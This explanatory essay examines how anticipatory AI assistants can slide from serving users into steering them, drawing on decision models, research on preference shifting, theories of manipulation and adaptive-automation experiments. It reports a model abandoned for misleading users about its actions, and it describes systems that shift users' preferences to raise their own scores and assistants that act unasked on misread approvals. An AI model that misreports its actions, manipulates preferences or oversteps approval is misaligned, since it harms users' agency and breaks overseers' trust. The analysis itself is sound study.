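# When anticipating user needs becomes steering users in AI assistants

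## What anticipatory assistants do and what agency means

An anticipatory AI assistant works out what a person probably wants and offers it, or does it, before the person asks. OpenAI's December 2, 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks earlier. The user's dot, as OpenAI calls its assistant, finds that the same set now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches lower prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

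Few people would mind, since they recover money they would probably have missed out on with a tap on a screen. But the user hadn't asked for any of this. The dot needed a record of the purchase, had to assume the user wanted the $300 back, and chose one remedy over others, such as returning the set and buying a better one.

Anticipation means acting on a guess about what a user wants before the user asks. The guess is an inferred preference, which is a want that the user has not stated but the assistant works out from behaviour, messages or context. Milder forms have existed for years, such as phone keyboards that guess the next word and streaming services that guess the next film. The assistants of 2026 can do much more, because they can read a person's mail and calendar and can also send messages, make bookings and buy things. This saves time and money when the guess is good, but if the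 guess is bad, or happens to suit the company behind the assistant, the assistant can make a decision that the user would have wanted to make personally.

### Three products of autumn 2026

Three large companies released anticipatory assistants between September and late October 2026. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes a contest for a place in users' daily routines. Information about how the assistants work comes mainly from the companies themselves, which have an interest in making the controls sound complete.

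Meta launched Muse in September. By late October, according to a Fortune headline, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was claiming more than 10 million users. Users message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it draws on conversations, connected apps, and material such as a recipe video saved on Instagram, which it can turn into a grocery list. It makes suggestions unprompted and can act on a detail mentioned only once. Users choose which apps it can reach and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Users can also tell it to forget particular things.

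OpenAI released dots on September 29 to subscribers on its more expensive plans, then extended them in December to the cheaper Plus plan. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to over 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. The announcement says the real value of a dot is finished work that arrives before the user thinks to ask for it. *Getting started with your dot* adds that a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and learns from there.

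OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that in October dots began texting some American users, on their own initiative, with updates that might be relevant to them. The Persian edition, *ChatGPT — یادداشت‌های انتشار* (2026), says that in November dots began making suggestions based on health data, such as moving a workout that conflicts with a meeting. Users decide which apps to connect and what a dot can do alone. They can limit a dot's initiative by narrowing that permission, leaving texting off or pausing the dot. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences about actions, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts.

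*Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents Anthropic's Claude Duet as an assistant for professionals and small business owners. Anthropic opened a waiting list on October 21, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. Duet monitors the apps that the user has connected, sends a short brief each morning, and otherwise writes only when something needs the user's attention. Anthropic promises that Duet checks with the user before it acts on their behalf. It also says that it built Duet to decide what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first, so a good deal depends on the model's judgement, including when to ask. According to Anthropic, an automatic classifier approves actions and guards against steps the user did not ask for.

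Much of what these products do is ordinary delegation, such as selling a car when a person tells Muse to, and involves little anticipation. Delegation and anticipation are harder to separate within a large task. Someone who asks for help with a dinner party has not asked for a particular menu or guest list, and an assistant that works alone for an hour will fill such gaps by inferring the person's preferences.

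### Four steps of initiative

An assistant can act on one and the same guess with more or less initiative. The television shows the range.

| Step | What the dot does | What a wrong guess costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing in the background | Compares prices, reads the shop's policy and fills in a refund form that the user has not seen | Little, apart from a search through their purchases |
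| Showing information | Reports that the price has dropped by $300 and that the shop matches lower prices | A moment of attention |
| Making an offer | Asks whether to send the refund request and waits for the answer | A moment of attention and a decision |
| Acting | Sends the refund request and mentions it afterwards | The trouble of withdrawing the request, if the shop allows it |

An offer is an unrequested suggestion that has no effect until the user accepts it. An unrequested action is something the assistant does on its own initiative, without the user's approval of that particular act. In OpenAI's example, the assistant makes an offer and waits for the user's response. *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell's Tom's Guide column published two days after the announcement, makes the same distinction with a different purchase. It distinguishes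 finding a better deal on an internet bill from signing the customer up with a new provider.

The words "that particular act" matter because a user can permit a whole class of actions without requesting each one. Suppose the user, pleased with the first refund, lets the dot file all such claims on its own. The next claim is still an unrequested action. This arrangement may be sensible, since nobody wants to approve every calendar reminder. But the user gave the permission with televisions in mind, and the dot may apply it to a gift from a relative or a purchase from a friend's shop, where the user would not have asked for a refund.

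The steps in the table are ordered by how much the assistant does without the user, not by how much it changes what the user ends up doing. A message that mentions the refund but not the fourteen-day window for returning the set to the shop may affect the user's decision more than many small automatic actions would. Background preparation also influences the user, since a completed form makes one option much easier than the rest. Designers have usually chosen among the steps by weighing the expected benefit of acting against the expected harm of a wrong guess, and that calculation needs to include what the user could lose besides time and money.

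### The three parts of agency

Agency is a person's capacity to form their own goals, choose among options they can see, and start, stop or reverse what an assistant does for them. It differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. A user can feel fully in control when an assistant has hidden half the options, or feel helpless when a single command would stop it.

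Anticipation can help people form goals. A dot with access to medical records can remind its user about preventive care, and a person who had never thought about a screening test may gladly decide to get one. Anthropic hopes that Duet will leave people room for ambitious projects that had felt out of reach, and less paperwork plausibly does that. The harm would come from an assistant that supplies goals too early or too often. Muse can act on something a person mentioned once, and a passing remark about running a marathon is a weak basis for a training plan. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a purer case because it suggests the user's own instructions. Since October, a test feature has proposed the user's next message, which the user can accept with the Tab key, edit or ignore. The feature is on by default but can be turned off, and nothing goes out until the user sends it. These controls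 leave the choice with the user, but after a few hours of pressing Tab, it may be hard for anyone to tell whose plan the project follows. Whether people do come to follow the assistant's plan in this way is an empirical question.

The television alert clearly adds to the user's options, because the user did not know about the price drop and now does. The same goes for a dot that watches several websites for flats. The risk is in what the assistant leaves out. A dot that shows only flats within the stated budget will never show the one that costs slightly more and is next to the user's work, and the user has no way of knowing it was left out. Duet's promise to write only when something needs attention carries the same risk. Every such filter saves attention by hiding things, and the user cannot see what was hidden. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary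 of reporting by the journalist Casey Newton, notes Zuckerberg's statement that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn more from suggestions that end in a purchase, which gives it a motive to have Muse favour them but does not establish that Muse does.

Product controls protect the user's control over execution better than they protect the other parts of agency. Assistants can also strengthen this control, for example by filing a refund claim that the user meant to file but never did. They threaten it when they do something that the user cannot undo or does not know about. In Newton's trial, a dot declined an invitation to appear on a radio show because it clashed with his schedule. If an assistant sends such a refusal without approval, the person loses the chance to move the other appointment, and an apology afterwards may not bring the invitation back.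 Knowing what the assistant has done matters as much as approving it. OpenAI abandoned one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September partly because it often misled users about which actions it had taken. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as much better aligned. A log like the one Meta describes is useful only to the extent that it is accurate and somebody reads it.

A user can control one of these parts without controlling the others, and an approval button mainly covers the last, execution. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI added to dots in November, lets a dot pay for things. Before it pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. This gives the user firm control over execution. But by the time the confirmation screen appears, the dot may have chosen the shop and the product, and also the goal if it suggested the purchase.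 The user can reject the sweater it chose without ever having seen the alternatives. More confirmation screens would not fix this, and they would cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from too many requests for approval.

### Shift and steering

A shift is the measured difference between what users choose with the assistant's initiative and what they choose without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 of every 100 television buyers claim the refund when their assistant stays silent, and 60 of every 100 claim it when the assistant makes the offer. The shift is 45 percentage points. This figure measures the size of the effect, not whether it is good. In this case, nearly all of the additional claimants would presumably be pleased. If they were shown exactly what the dot did and told that they would probably not have claimed otherwise, they would ask it to do the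 same next time.

Suppose a different assistant earns a share of sales and detects the same price drop. It says nothing about the refund and suggests a larger television from the same shop. Purchases of the larger set rise from 5 in 100 buyers to 20 in 100, a shift of 15 percentage points. Some of those buyers wanted a bigger screen and are happy to have learned of it. Others would be angry to hear that the assistant had found a $300 refund and not told them. For them the shift was steering, meaning a shift that the user would not endorse if shown what the assistant did and its effect.

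An assistant can steer users in this sense without bad intent. If an assistant with no commercial stake wrongly inferred a taste for large screens, it could produce the same 15-point shift and the same annoyed customers. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how objectionable it is, since the larger of the two shifts above was the welcome one. One weakness of the endorsement test is that people who already own the larger television may convince themselves that they wanted it. Still, the test relies on the judgment of the person whose choice was influenced, and it requires that they know the facts.

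A user can also lose agency without any shift in the outcome. If a buyer would have claimed the refund anyway and the dot files the claim unasked, the outcome is the same, so comparing outcomes won't show that the buyer had no part in the decision. This hardly matters for a refund, but it matters more for a reply to a friend or a choice of doctor, where people often care about having decided for themselves.

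Three questions remain. At which of the four steps does the loss of agency occur, and which part of agency does it affect? How can anyone measure the loss, when people's feeling of control is an unreliable guide and they may welcome a shift? Which limits on design can the evidence justify, whether companies adopt them or the law requires them? Limits can also hurt users. A ban on assistants raising anything users didn't ask about would spare the second buyer the sales pitch but cost the first buyer $300.

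## Decision models of when an assistant should act unasked

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gave an exact rule for weighing expected benefit against expected harm in LookOut, an experimental scheduling aid for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. It was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

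### Deriving the threshold

A user either wants a service or doesn't, and the program either acts or stays idle. That makes four outcomes, and Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. Two differences between these numbers matter. Let B be the benefit of a wanted act compared with doing nothing, and C the cost of an unwanted act compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the act, acting beats doing nothing when

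p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the program should act when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does three times as much harm, it should act when that likelihood is above 75%.

The threshold for acting depends on the user's situation. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted act then does more damage, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if a wanted service fails to appear. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or directly set one probability at which it would ask and another at which it would act.

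Besides acting or staying silent, an assistant can ask. Suppose an assistant can decline meeting invitations that clash with the user's calendar. The following numbers are invented and measure time saved or lost compared with staying silent. Declining an invitation saves 10 minutes of correspondence if the user wanted to decline it, but adds 30 minutes of apologies and rearranging if the user wanted to accept. Offering to decline saves 8 minutes if the user wants the offer, since reading and approving it takes 2, and wastes half a minute if the user doesn't.

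If p is the probability that the assistant's guess is good, an offer beats silence when 8p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), which means p is above 0.5/8.5, or about 6%. Acting saves 2 more minutes than an offer on a good guess but loses 29.5 more on a bad one, so it beats an offer when 2p is greater than 29.5(1 − p), which means p is above 29.5/31.5, or about 94%.

| Confidence that the user wants to decline | Expected minutes saved by an offer | Expected minutes saved by acting | Best choice |
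|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1 | −28 | Silence |
| 60% | 4.6 | −6 | Offer |
| 80% | 6.3 | 2 | Offer |
| 95% | 7.6 | 8 | Act |

At 80% confidence, acting is better than silence but much worse than asking. A designer who compared only acting with silence would let the assistant act at 75% confidence or above.

Design changes can lower the threshold for acting without asking. If the user could undo a mistaken refusal in 5 minutes instead of 30, the threshold would fall to about 69%. An undo button therefore makes each mistake less harmful but, under this rule, also justifies more unrequested actions. If approving took 4 minutes instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about 88%, because asking would be less useful.

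Measuring utility in minutes also leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. If the user would give up more than 2 minutes to have a say, then even a correct unrequested refusal is worth less than a correct offer, and the assistant should never act alone, however confident it is. Horvitz's rule can include this value, because utilities can reflect anything the user cares about. But time is much easier to measure, and a designer who measures only time will set the threshold for acting too low.

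The rule works equally well with someone else's utilities. Suppose a company earns a commission each time its assistant acts, whether or not the user wanted the act. If the company values that commission at 20 minutes and adds it to the user's utility from acting, the assistant needs to be only 25% sure that the user wants the act, instead of 75%, before acting beats staying silent.

### When the assistant learns from its own offers

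An assistant has to estimate the probability used in this calculation, usually from the user's behaviour. LookOut kept learning from what users did. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as relevant to scheduling. It learned how long to wait before stepping in by timing how long users read a message before they started scheduling by hand, so its own prompts didn't affect the timing data. When an assistant learns from responses to its own offers, those offers can influence the data.

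Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user is invited to lunch with colleagues every Friday, during an hour set aside for work, and wants to skip it 60% of the time. The assistant starts with the correct estimate of 60% and offers to decline each invitation. The user approves when they want to skip lunch, and otherwise ignores the offer and goes. But the assistant treats every offer the user doesn't refuse as a sign that it guessed right, and each one moves its estimate a tenth of the remaining way to 100%.

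The assistant's doubt starts at 40% and falls to 40% × 0.9ⁿ after n offers. After 17 offers, the doubt is 6.7% and asking is still the best choice. After 18, it is 6.0%, which puts the assistant's confidence above the upper threshold, so it declines the next invitation without asking, even though the user's preference hasn't changed. The assistant expects each unrequested refusal to save 7.6 minutes, but on average the user loses 6 minutes. Continued offers would have saved 4.6 minutes.

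Counting only approvals would have kept the estimate near 60%. This fix works as long as the offers don't change the user's preferences. But suppose that easy refusals lead the user to skip more lunches, so the colleagues stop saving a seat and the lunches become less appealing. The user now approves 19 offers out of 20. The assistant's 95% confidence is accurate, and it follows the rule correctly when it acts, even though it helped create the preference it now satisfies. It can't tell from its records whether this happened or the user simply got tired of the lunches. A holdout test, in which it makes no offers on randomly chosen Fridays, could help. Once the assistant starts acting without asking, it stops receiving approvals too, and its only remaining evidence is complaints from a user who may not have noticed the refusals.

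### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

Computer scientists have studied the second version of this loop formally. The usual model of an AI system that makes a series of decisions uses a single, fixed reward function to score each result. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the person's reward function change over time, including through the system's own actions.

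In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob currently rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. It comes out ahead after three steps, so if it plans at least that far, it will convert him. The system has this incentive even if no one programs it to change Bob's mind, because Bob supplies its score and it can change how he rates. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the switch between them is permanent. If the person's average long-run rating can be higher after the switch than it could ever be before, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

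Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. Scoring each of an assistant's offers by whether the user accepts it today therefore doesn't ensure that the assistant won't influence the user.

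*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier simulation of this problem, in which systems were trained to recommend content to users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked a single step ahead. But the long-term system had kept users engaged with things they had not originally wanted. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial tastes, its score fell to −0.08, and the single-step system's fell to 1.99.

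The researchers next trained a long-term system that was also rewarded for recommending content users would have liked given their starting tastes, or given the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. Engagement dropped by about 30%, to 5.28, while the score by starting tastes rose to 6.21. This improvement was partly expected, because the researchers judged the system by the measures they had trained it on. They also designed the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would be rewarded, and gave the simulated users a tendency to adopt whatever tastes were easiest to satisfy. The simulation shows that an incentive to shift tastes can produce large shifts and that a penalty can restrain them, but measuring how much suggestions influence real people would require experiments with real people.

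### Whose preferences should count

A penalty for shifting preferences needs a starting point to measure from, and every possible starting point has problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The table shows how the main starting points they compare apply to her case.

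| Preferences that count | What the assistant does for Alice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: Alice when she set the rule | Refuses to order | Ties her to an old wish even if she had good reason to change her mind |
| Present: Alice at each moment | Places the order | Rewards the assistant for making her easier to please |
| Later: Alice looking back | Soothes her worries about health, if that leaves her more satisfied | Ignores all her earlier objections |
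| Uninfluenced: Alice as she would have become without the assistant | Follows an estimate of what she would have wanted | Gives no credit for helping her to form better goals |
| Reflective: Alice informed and thinking clearly | Follows what that Alice would choose | Somebody has to decide what that is |

An assistant that serves only a user's earlier preferences can also steer the user against their later wishes. Earlier preferences seem like the safest choice because an assistant that ignores later ones should have no reason to alter them. But in another of the paper's examples, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one, though he will hate it if he does. An assistant that follows his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him one against his new wishes.

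The fourth option requires an estimate of what would happen without the assistant. The 2022 simulation used random recommendations for this. They are a tolerable substitute for having no recommender, but a personal assistant that declined invitations at random would do harm. Silence is the more natural comparison for personal assistants, and the measure of a shift uses it as the baseline.

The endorsement test for steering relies on reflective preferences. Bob's case is hard for this test because, as a believer, he could read a full account of his conversion and be grateful. Asking users beforehand what kinds of influence they would welcome adds a judgment that the assistant has not yet influenced, though that judgment can also be wrong.

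Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious way around the choice, which is to let the system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. A $300 refund on a television would probably pass this test. Anything that turns Bob into a believer fails, so in his case the system must do nothing. The test would also block much valuable help, because teaching and therapy often aim at changes that the person does not yet want. Still, it sensibly suggests that an assistant can take more initiative where a person's earlier, present and later selves would agree, as on refunds, and that even a polite offer deserves care where they would probably differ, as on Alice's diet.

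### Needs that users don't know they have

These models all favour restraint, but they can miss the drawbacks of staying silent. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that people cannot ask about something they don't know is missing. For example, someone who has never heard that two medicines can interact will not ask whether theirs do. They also argue that most anticipatory systems help little here, because these systems extrapolate from past behaviour and assume that the user's goals are already settled.

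The threshold rule can fail when a user is unaware of a risk. LookOut estimated whether the user had a particular goal, but someone unaware of a risk has no goal to detect. The estimate therefore comes out near zero, and the program stays silent when information might be most useful. One solution is to estimate whether the user would want the information once they knew what it was. The rule then supports speaking up at very low confidence when the stakes are high. For example, a warning that wastes half a minute when it's irrelevant and saves 100 minutes when it's needed is worth giving if the chance that it's needed is above 0.5%.

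The solution has two drawbacks. A user's past behaviour can't confirm a guess about a want the user has never had, so the assistant's developers have great freedom to decide what people would want if they knew about it. And an assistant that gives every warning above the 0.5% threshold will give so many that users become less likely to read the one that matters. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah accept that unfamiliar possibilities can distract, overwhelm or harm people, so they call for limits on the timing and scope of interventions, partly to avoid steering people prematurely. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own.

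Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROPER Agents*, trained a language model to list considerations that a user's question leaves out. A second step picks a limited number of these, favouring likely and varied ones, and a third works them into the answer. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 5. With a small Llama base model, the average grade rose from 2.19 to 3.86 on medical questions and from 2.34 to 4.06 on shopping questions. It rose less on programming problems, where the task is already well specified, from 1.26 to 2.13.

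That pattern fits the argument, since the gains were largest where people are most likely to overlook something. But the grading instructions rewarded appropriate proactive guidance, the quality the system was built to add, and no patient or shopper said whether the additions helped. The system also responds only after the user has asked something, and adding a forgotten consideration to an answer is much less intrusive than raising it unprompted.

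### Timing and trust

Even a correct guess about what a user needs can be unwelcome at a bad moment. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when the message was longer, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted how long it waited before offering help. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An surveys later research and finds two bodies of work that hardly cite each other. Research from 1999 to 2017 carefully measured the burden of interruptions but had no assistant that could do much. Work from 2024 to 2026 has capable assistants but treats that burden piecemeal, as false alarms in one paper and mental load in another.

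An sees measurement as the main obstacle. Mobile health programs can learn when to send a prompt because they randomize the timing and measure the effect on a validated outcome. General assistants have no agreed outcome of that kind. A company can calculate thresholds precisely, but it has no validated measure of how much an interruption harms users or how much a good guess helps them.

Some recent studies isolate timing by holding the content fixed. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) compares when an AI agent delivers a set message in a group chat with when the participants would prefer it. Many earlier tests assumed there was one correct moment to speak, and often used artificial conversations. *When2Talk* (2026) compares two policies for an agent that talks to car passengers. One speaks at every detected event, while the other can also wait or say nothing, and the wording is the same whenever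 both speak. The choice between silence, offer and action leaves out waiting, which often does little harm. For example, a proposal to decline Friday's lunch can usually wait until the user finishes a phone call.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) adds trust to the calculation. It argues that an assistant needs to do useful work, do it at the right time, and go only as far as the user is comfortable with, whether that means preparing something, suggesting it or carrying it out. It tests these separately in ten simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days, each with three user profiles that differ in how much independence they allow. Across 23 combinations of models and supporting software, doing useful work correlated only weakly with choosing the right degree of independence (r = 0.34), so a more capable assistant is not reliably better at knowing when to stop and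 ask. AI judges also tended to miss the difference, and gave high marks for trust to agents that did the task well.

In a companion study, 30 participants responded to scenarios in which an assistant sometimes went further than they preferred or not far enough. Their trust fell sharply after a single mismatch, even when the result was correct, and did not always recover when the assistant went back to behaving as they liked. The sample was small and the situations were imagined, so the study is weak evidence for the size of the effect. But it does point to an ambiguity in the threshold rule, because "the user wants the act" can mean that the user wants the lunch declined or that the user wants the assistant to decline it. An assistant may be 95% sure that the user wants the lunch declined without having a good estimate of whether the user wants the assistant to do it.

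### Two accounts of manipulation

Philosophers who write about manipulation focus on how an influence works, regardless of what the person later thinks of the result. In a prominent account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is unaware of and could not easily discover by trying to understand what was affecting their decision.

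In the Friday lunch example, the user can see each offer but not that the assistant counts an ignored offer as agreement. A user who knew this would refuse unwanted offers instead of ignoring them, and the assistant would never have reached 94%. The account therefore identifies the right fault, provided that the user could not easily have found this out. A sentence deep in the settings might be enough to make the influence no longer hidden, even if hardly anyone read it. The account also probably does not cover accidents. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, suggests that its most plausible version requires someone to hide the influence on purpose, but the learning loop can arise without anyone doing so.

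Klenk rejects the account altogether because manipulation can happen in the open. A father who keeps telling his daughter how terrified her parents will be if she travels to New York may manipulate her into cancelling, even though she sees what he is doing. If manipulation had to be hidden, she could end it by noticing it, and the natural remedy would be to train people to be more alert while leaving the manipulator alone.

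Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, which means trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they have for it. The test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

Suppose the assistant can word its offer in two ways. One is "Decline Friday lunch?" The other adds that the user set the hour aside for a budget report and has missed the last three lunches. The longer version gives the user something to judge by, and might well lead to a refusal. An assistant that maximises minutes saved gives no weight to whether the user can judge the offer, and will pick whichever version gets quicker approvals. On Klenk's account that is manipulative, though nothing is hidden. By the same standard, the longer message is manipulative too if the company kept it only because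 it won more approvals, and so is much of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this, and holds that manipulation in this sense is often permissible, as when parents manage small children. The account can help designers consider what an offer tells the user and why, but a ban on everything it covers would remove many harmless prompts.

Klenk also doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, arguing that most AI systems cannot even grasp causes. Current language models can explain in a sentence why someone might or might not want to skip a lunch. Whether they include such reasons when they offer help depends largely on what their developers reward.

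Neither account deals well with the nineteenth Friday, when the assistant declines the invitation on its own. Both describe ways of influencing a person's decision, but the user makes no decision that day. Honest, well-reasoned offers would not have helped, because the assistant had stopped making offers. A rule against treating ignored offers as permission, however many there were, would have helped.

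## Simulator experiments on adaptive automation

Decision models treat each offer or action as a separate decision and leave out what happens to people who work alongside automation for hours and come to rely on it. Engineers have studied this for decades in simulated cockpits, control rooms and military command posts, where they can deliberately make the automation fail and see whether the person notices and copes. Much of this work has had the same goal as today's assistants. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, describe the appeal of adaptive systems as the prospect of computers that act like good human assistants, who see what is needed and supply it without being asked.

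### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For example, if a landlord emails a tenant to offer a new lease at a higher rent, the tenant's email assistant could do very little or nearly everything.

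| Function | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows all messages in order of arrival | Puts the landlord's message at the top and hides others |
| Analysing it | Leaves the tenant to read the lease | Reports that the rent rises by 6% and the offer ends on Friday |
| Choosing | Lists accepting, refusing and bargaining as possible replies | Settles on accepting |
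| Acting | Leaves the tenant to write and send the reply | Sends the acceptance |

These functions do not correspond one-to-one with the four steps of initiative. An assistant that only shows information automates gathering and analysis. One that makes an offer also automates much of the choosing, because it has already chosen the reply it asks the tenant to approve. One that acts without being asked can automate all four functions.

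Engineers often use a ten-level scale for choosing and acting, which Inagaki (2003) sets out in *Adaptive Automation*. At level 2 the computer lists all the options. At level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. An assistant that drafts an acceptance and waits for the tenant's approval is at level 5. If it announces that it will accept at noon unless the tenant objects, it is at level 6. Accepting this way is an unrequested action, even though the announcement looks like an offer, because the acceptance goes out even if the tenant never sees the announcement.

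A single overall level of automation can hide big differences between functions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, cite the American missile defence system THAAD, whose computers do much of the information gathering, analysis and choosing, while a person keeps control of the final action. A dot that shops with ChatGPT Wallet has much the same profile.

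High automation is sometimes clearly better, and Inagaki gives two examples from aviation. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet, because an alarm in those seconds could do more harm than good. In the second example, a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit high ground, but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake together. The pilots had no time to answer a question, and the machine could have inferred what they wanted with near certainty, which an assistant can rarely do with a tenant's wishes.

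### Where the losses appear

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what will probably happen next. A tenant has it if they know what the assistant has told the landlord, what that commits them to and what the landlord is likely to do. People can lose situation awareness when automation works well, because they have less reason to pay attention.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. The correlation is +1 if an outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. It measures how consistent the relationship is, but not how large the gains or losses are.

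| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help in routine conditions and hurt when things went wrong. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The result for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance, and two of the 11 experiments found that awareness improved with more automation.

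For assistants, the most useful finding is where the losses grow. In six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose or carry out an action, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people recover much worse once the machine has taken over some of the choosing, probably because making choices keeps them aware of the situation. But the −0.90 appears to rest on just two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1 that average out to about that, and on their own they would be weak evidence for a design rule.

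Experiments with wrong advice support the same conclusion. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 study by Rovira and colleagues in which people had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit in a simulated battle and pick a friendly unit to attack it. Some participants got a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances, and had to judge for themselves. Others got a ranked list of all the pairings, the top three, or only the top one. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

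When the aid was right, people decided more accurately, and recommending the single best choice helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for everyone given a recommendation, but not for those given only facts. Accuracy fell even with the full ranked list, which hid no options. It fell further with the aid that was right 80% of the time than with the one that was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had fewer chances to learn to doubt it. A 1990 air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury also found that bad advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information about the target.

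An invented example shows how averages can conceal this. Suppose people working alone get 80 decisions in 100 right. With a recommendation, they get 90 in 100 right when the advice is good and 40 in 100 when it is bad. The aid gains 10 points on good advice and loses 40 on bad, so it raises average accuracy once more than 80% of its advice is good. Now suppose the designers improve it until 95% of its advice is good, and users check it so rarely that they get only 20 in 100 right when it errs. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5%, which is better than working alone. But when the aid is wrong, people do far worse than they would without it. An assistant's maker would see the average improve even if some users had followed bad advice and signed the wrong lease.

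If these results carry over to AI assistants, an approval button protects users less than it seems to. The people in these experiments made the final decision and could reject every recommendation, but much of the loss had already occurred when the machine recommended one option as the best. The equivalent step in an assistant is making an offer.

### Who makes the switch, and on what signal

Adaptive automation is one proposed remedy. O'Hara and Higgins, in their report for the American nuclear regulator, define it as changing the degree of automation during a task in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. The system decides when to take over, and it hands work back during quiet periods to keep the person alert and in practice. In adaptable automation, the person makes these decisions. Both differ from static automation, in which the designer fixes the division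 of work in advance.

An adaptive system needs a signal for when to switch. Researchers usually distinguish five kinds of trigger. De Greef and Arciszewski discuss the problems with several of them in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A missile comes within a set distance and nobody has responded | Covers only events that the designers foresaw |
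| Performance | An operator misses more than half of the changes on a map | Responds only once performance has dropped |
| Physiology | Brain signals or heart rate suggest overload | People under strain may still be doing well |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts overload or intentions from the task and recent activity | The model may not fit this particular person |
| Combination | Performance falls while heart rate rises | More complicated, with less research behind it |

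Consumer assistants rely mainly on events, such as a fall in price, and on models of what the user wants. Some experimental assistants also use physiological signals. However, as Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, detecting a change in a person's condition does not establish what the change means or whether the automation should step in. For example, a tenant's heart may be racing because they are upset about the rent and want to write the reply themselves.

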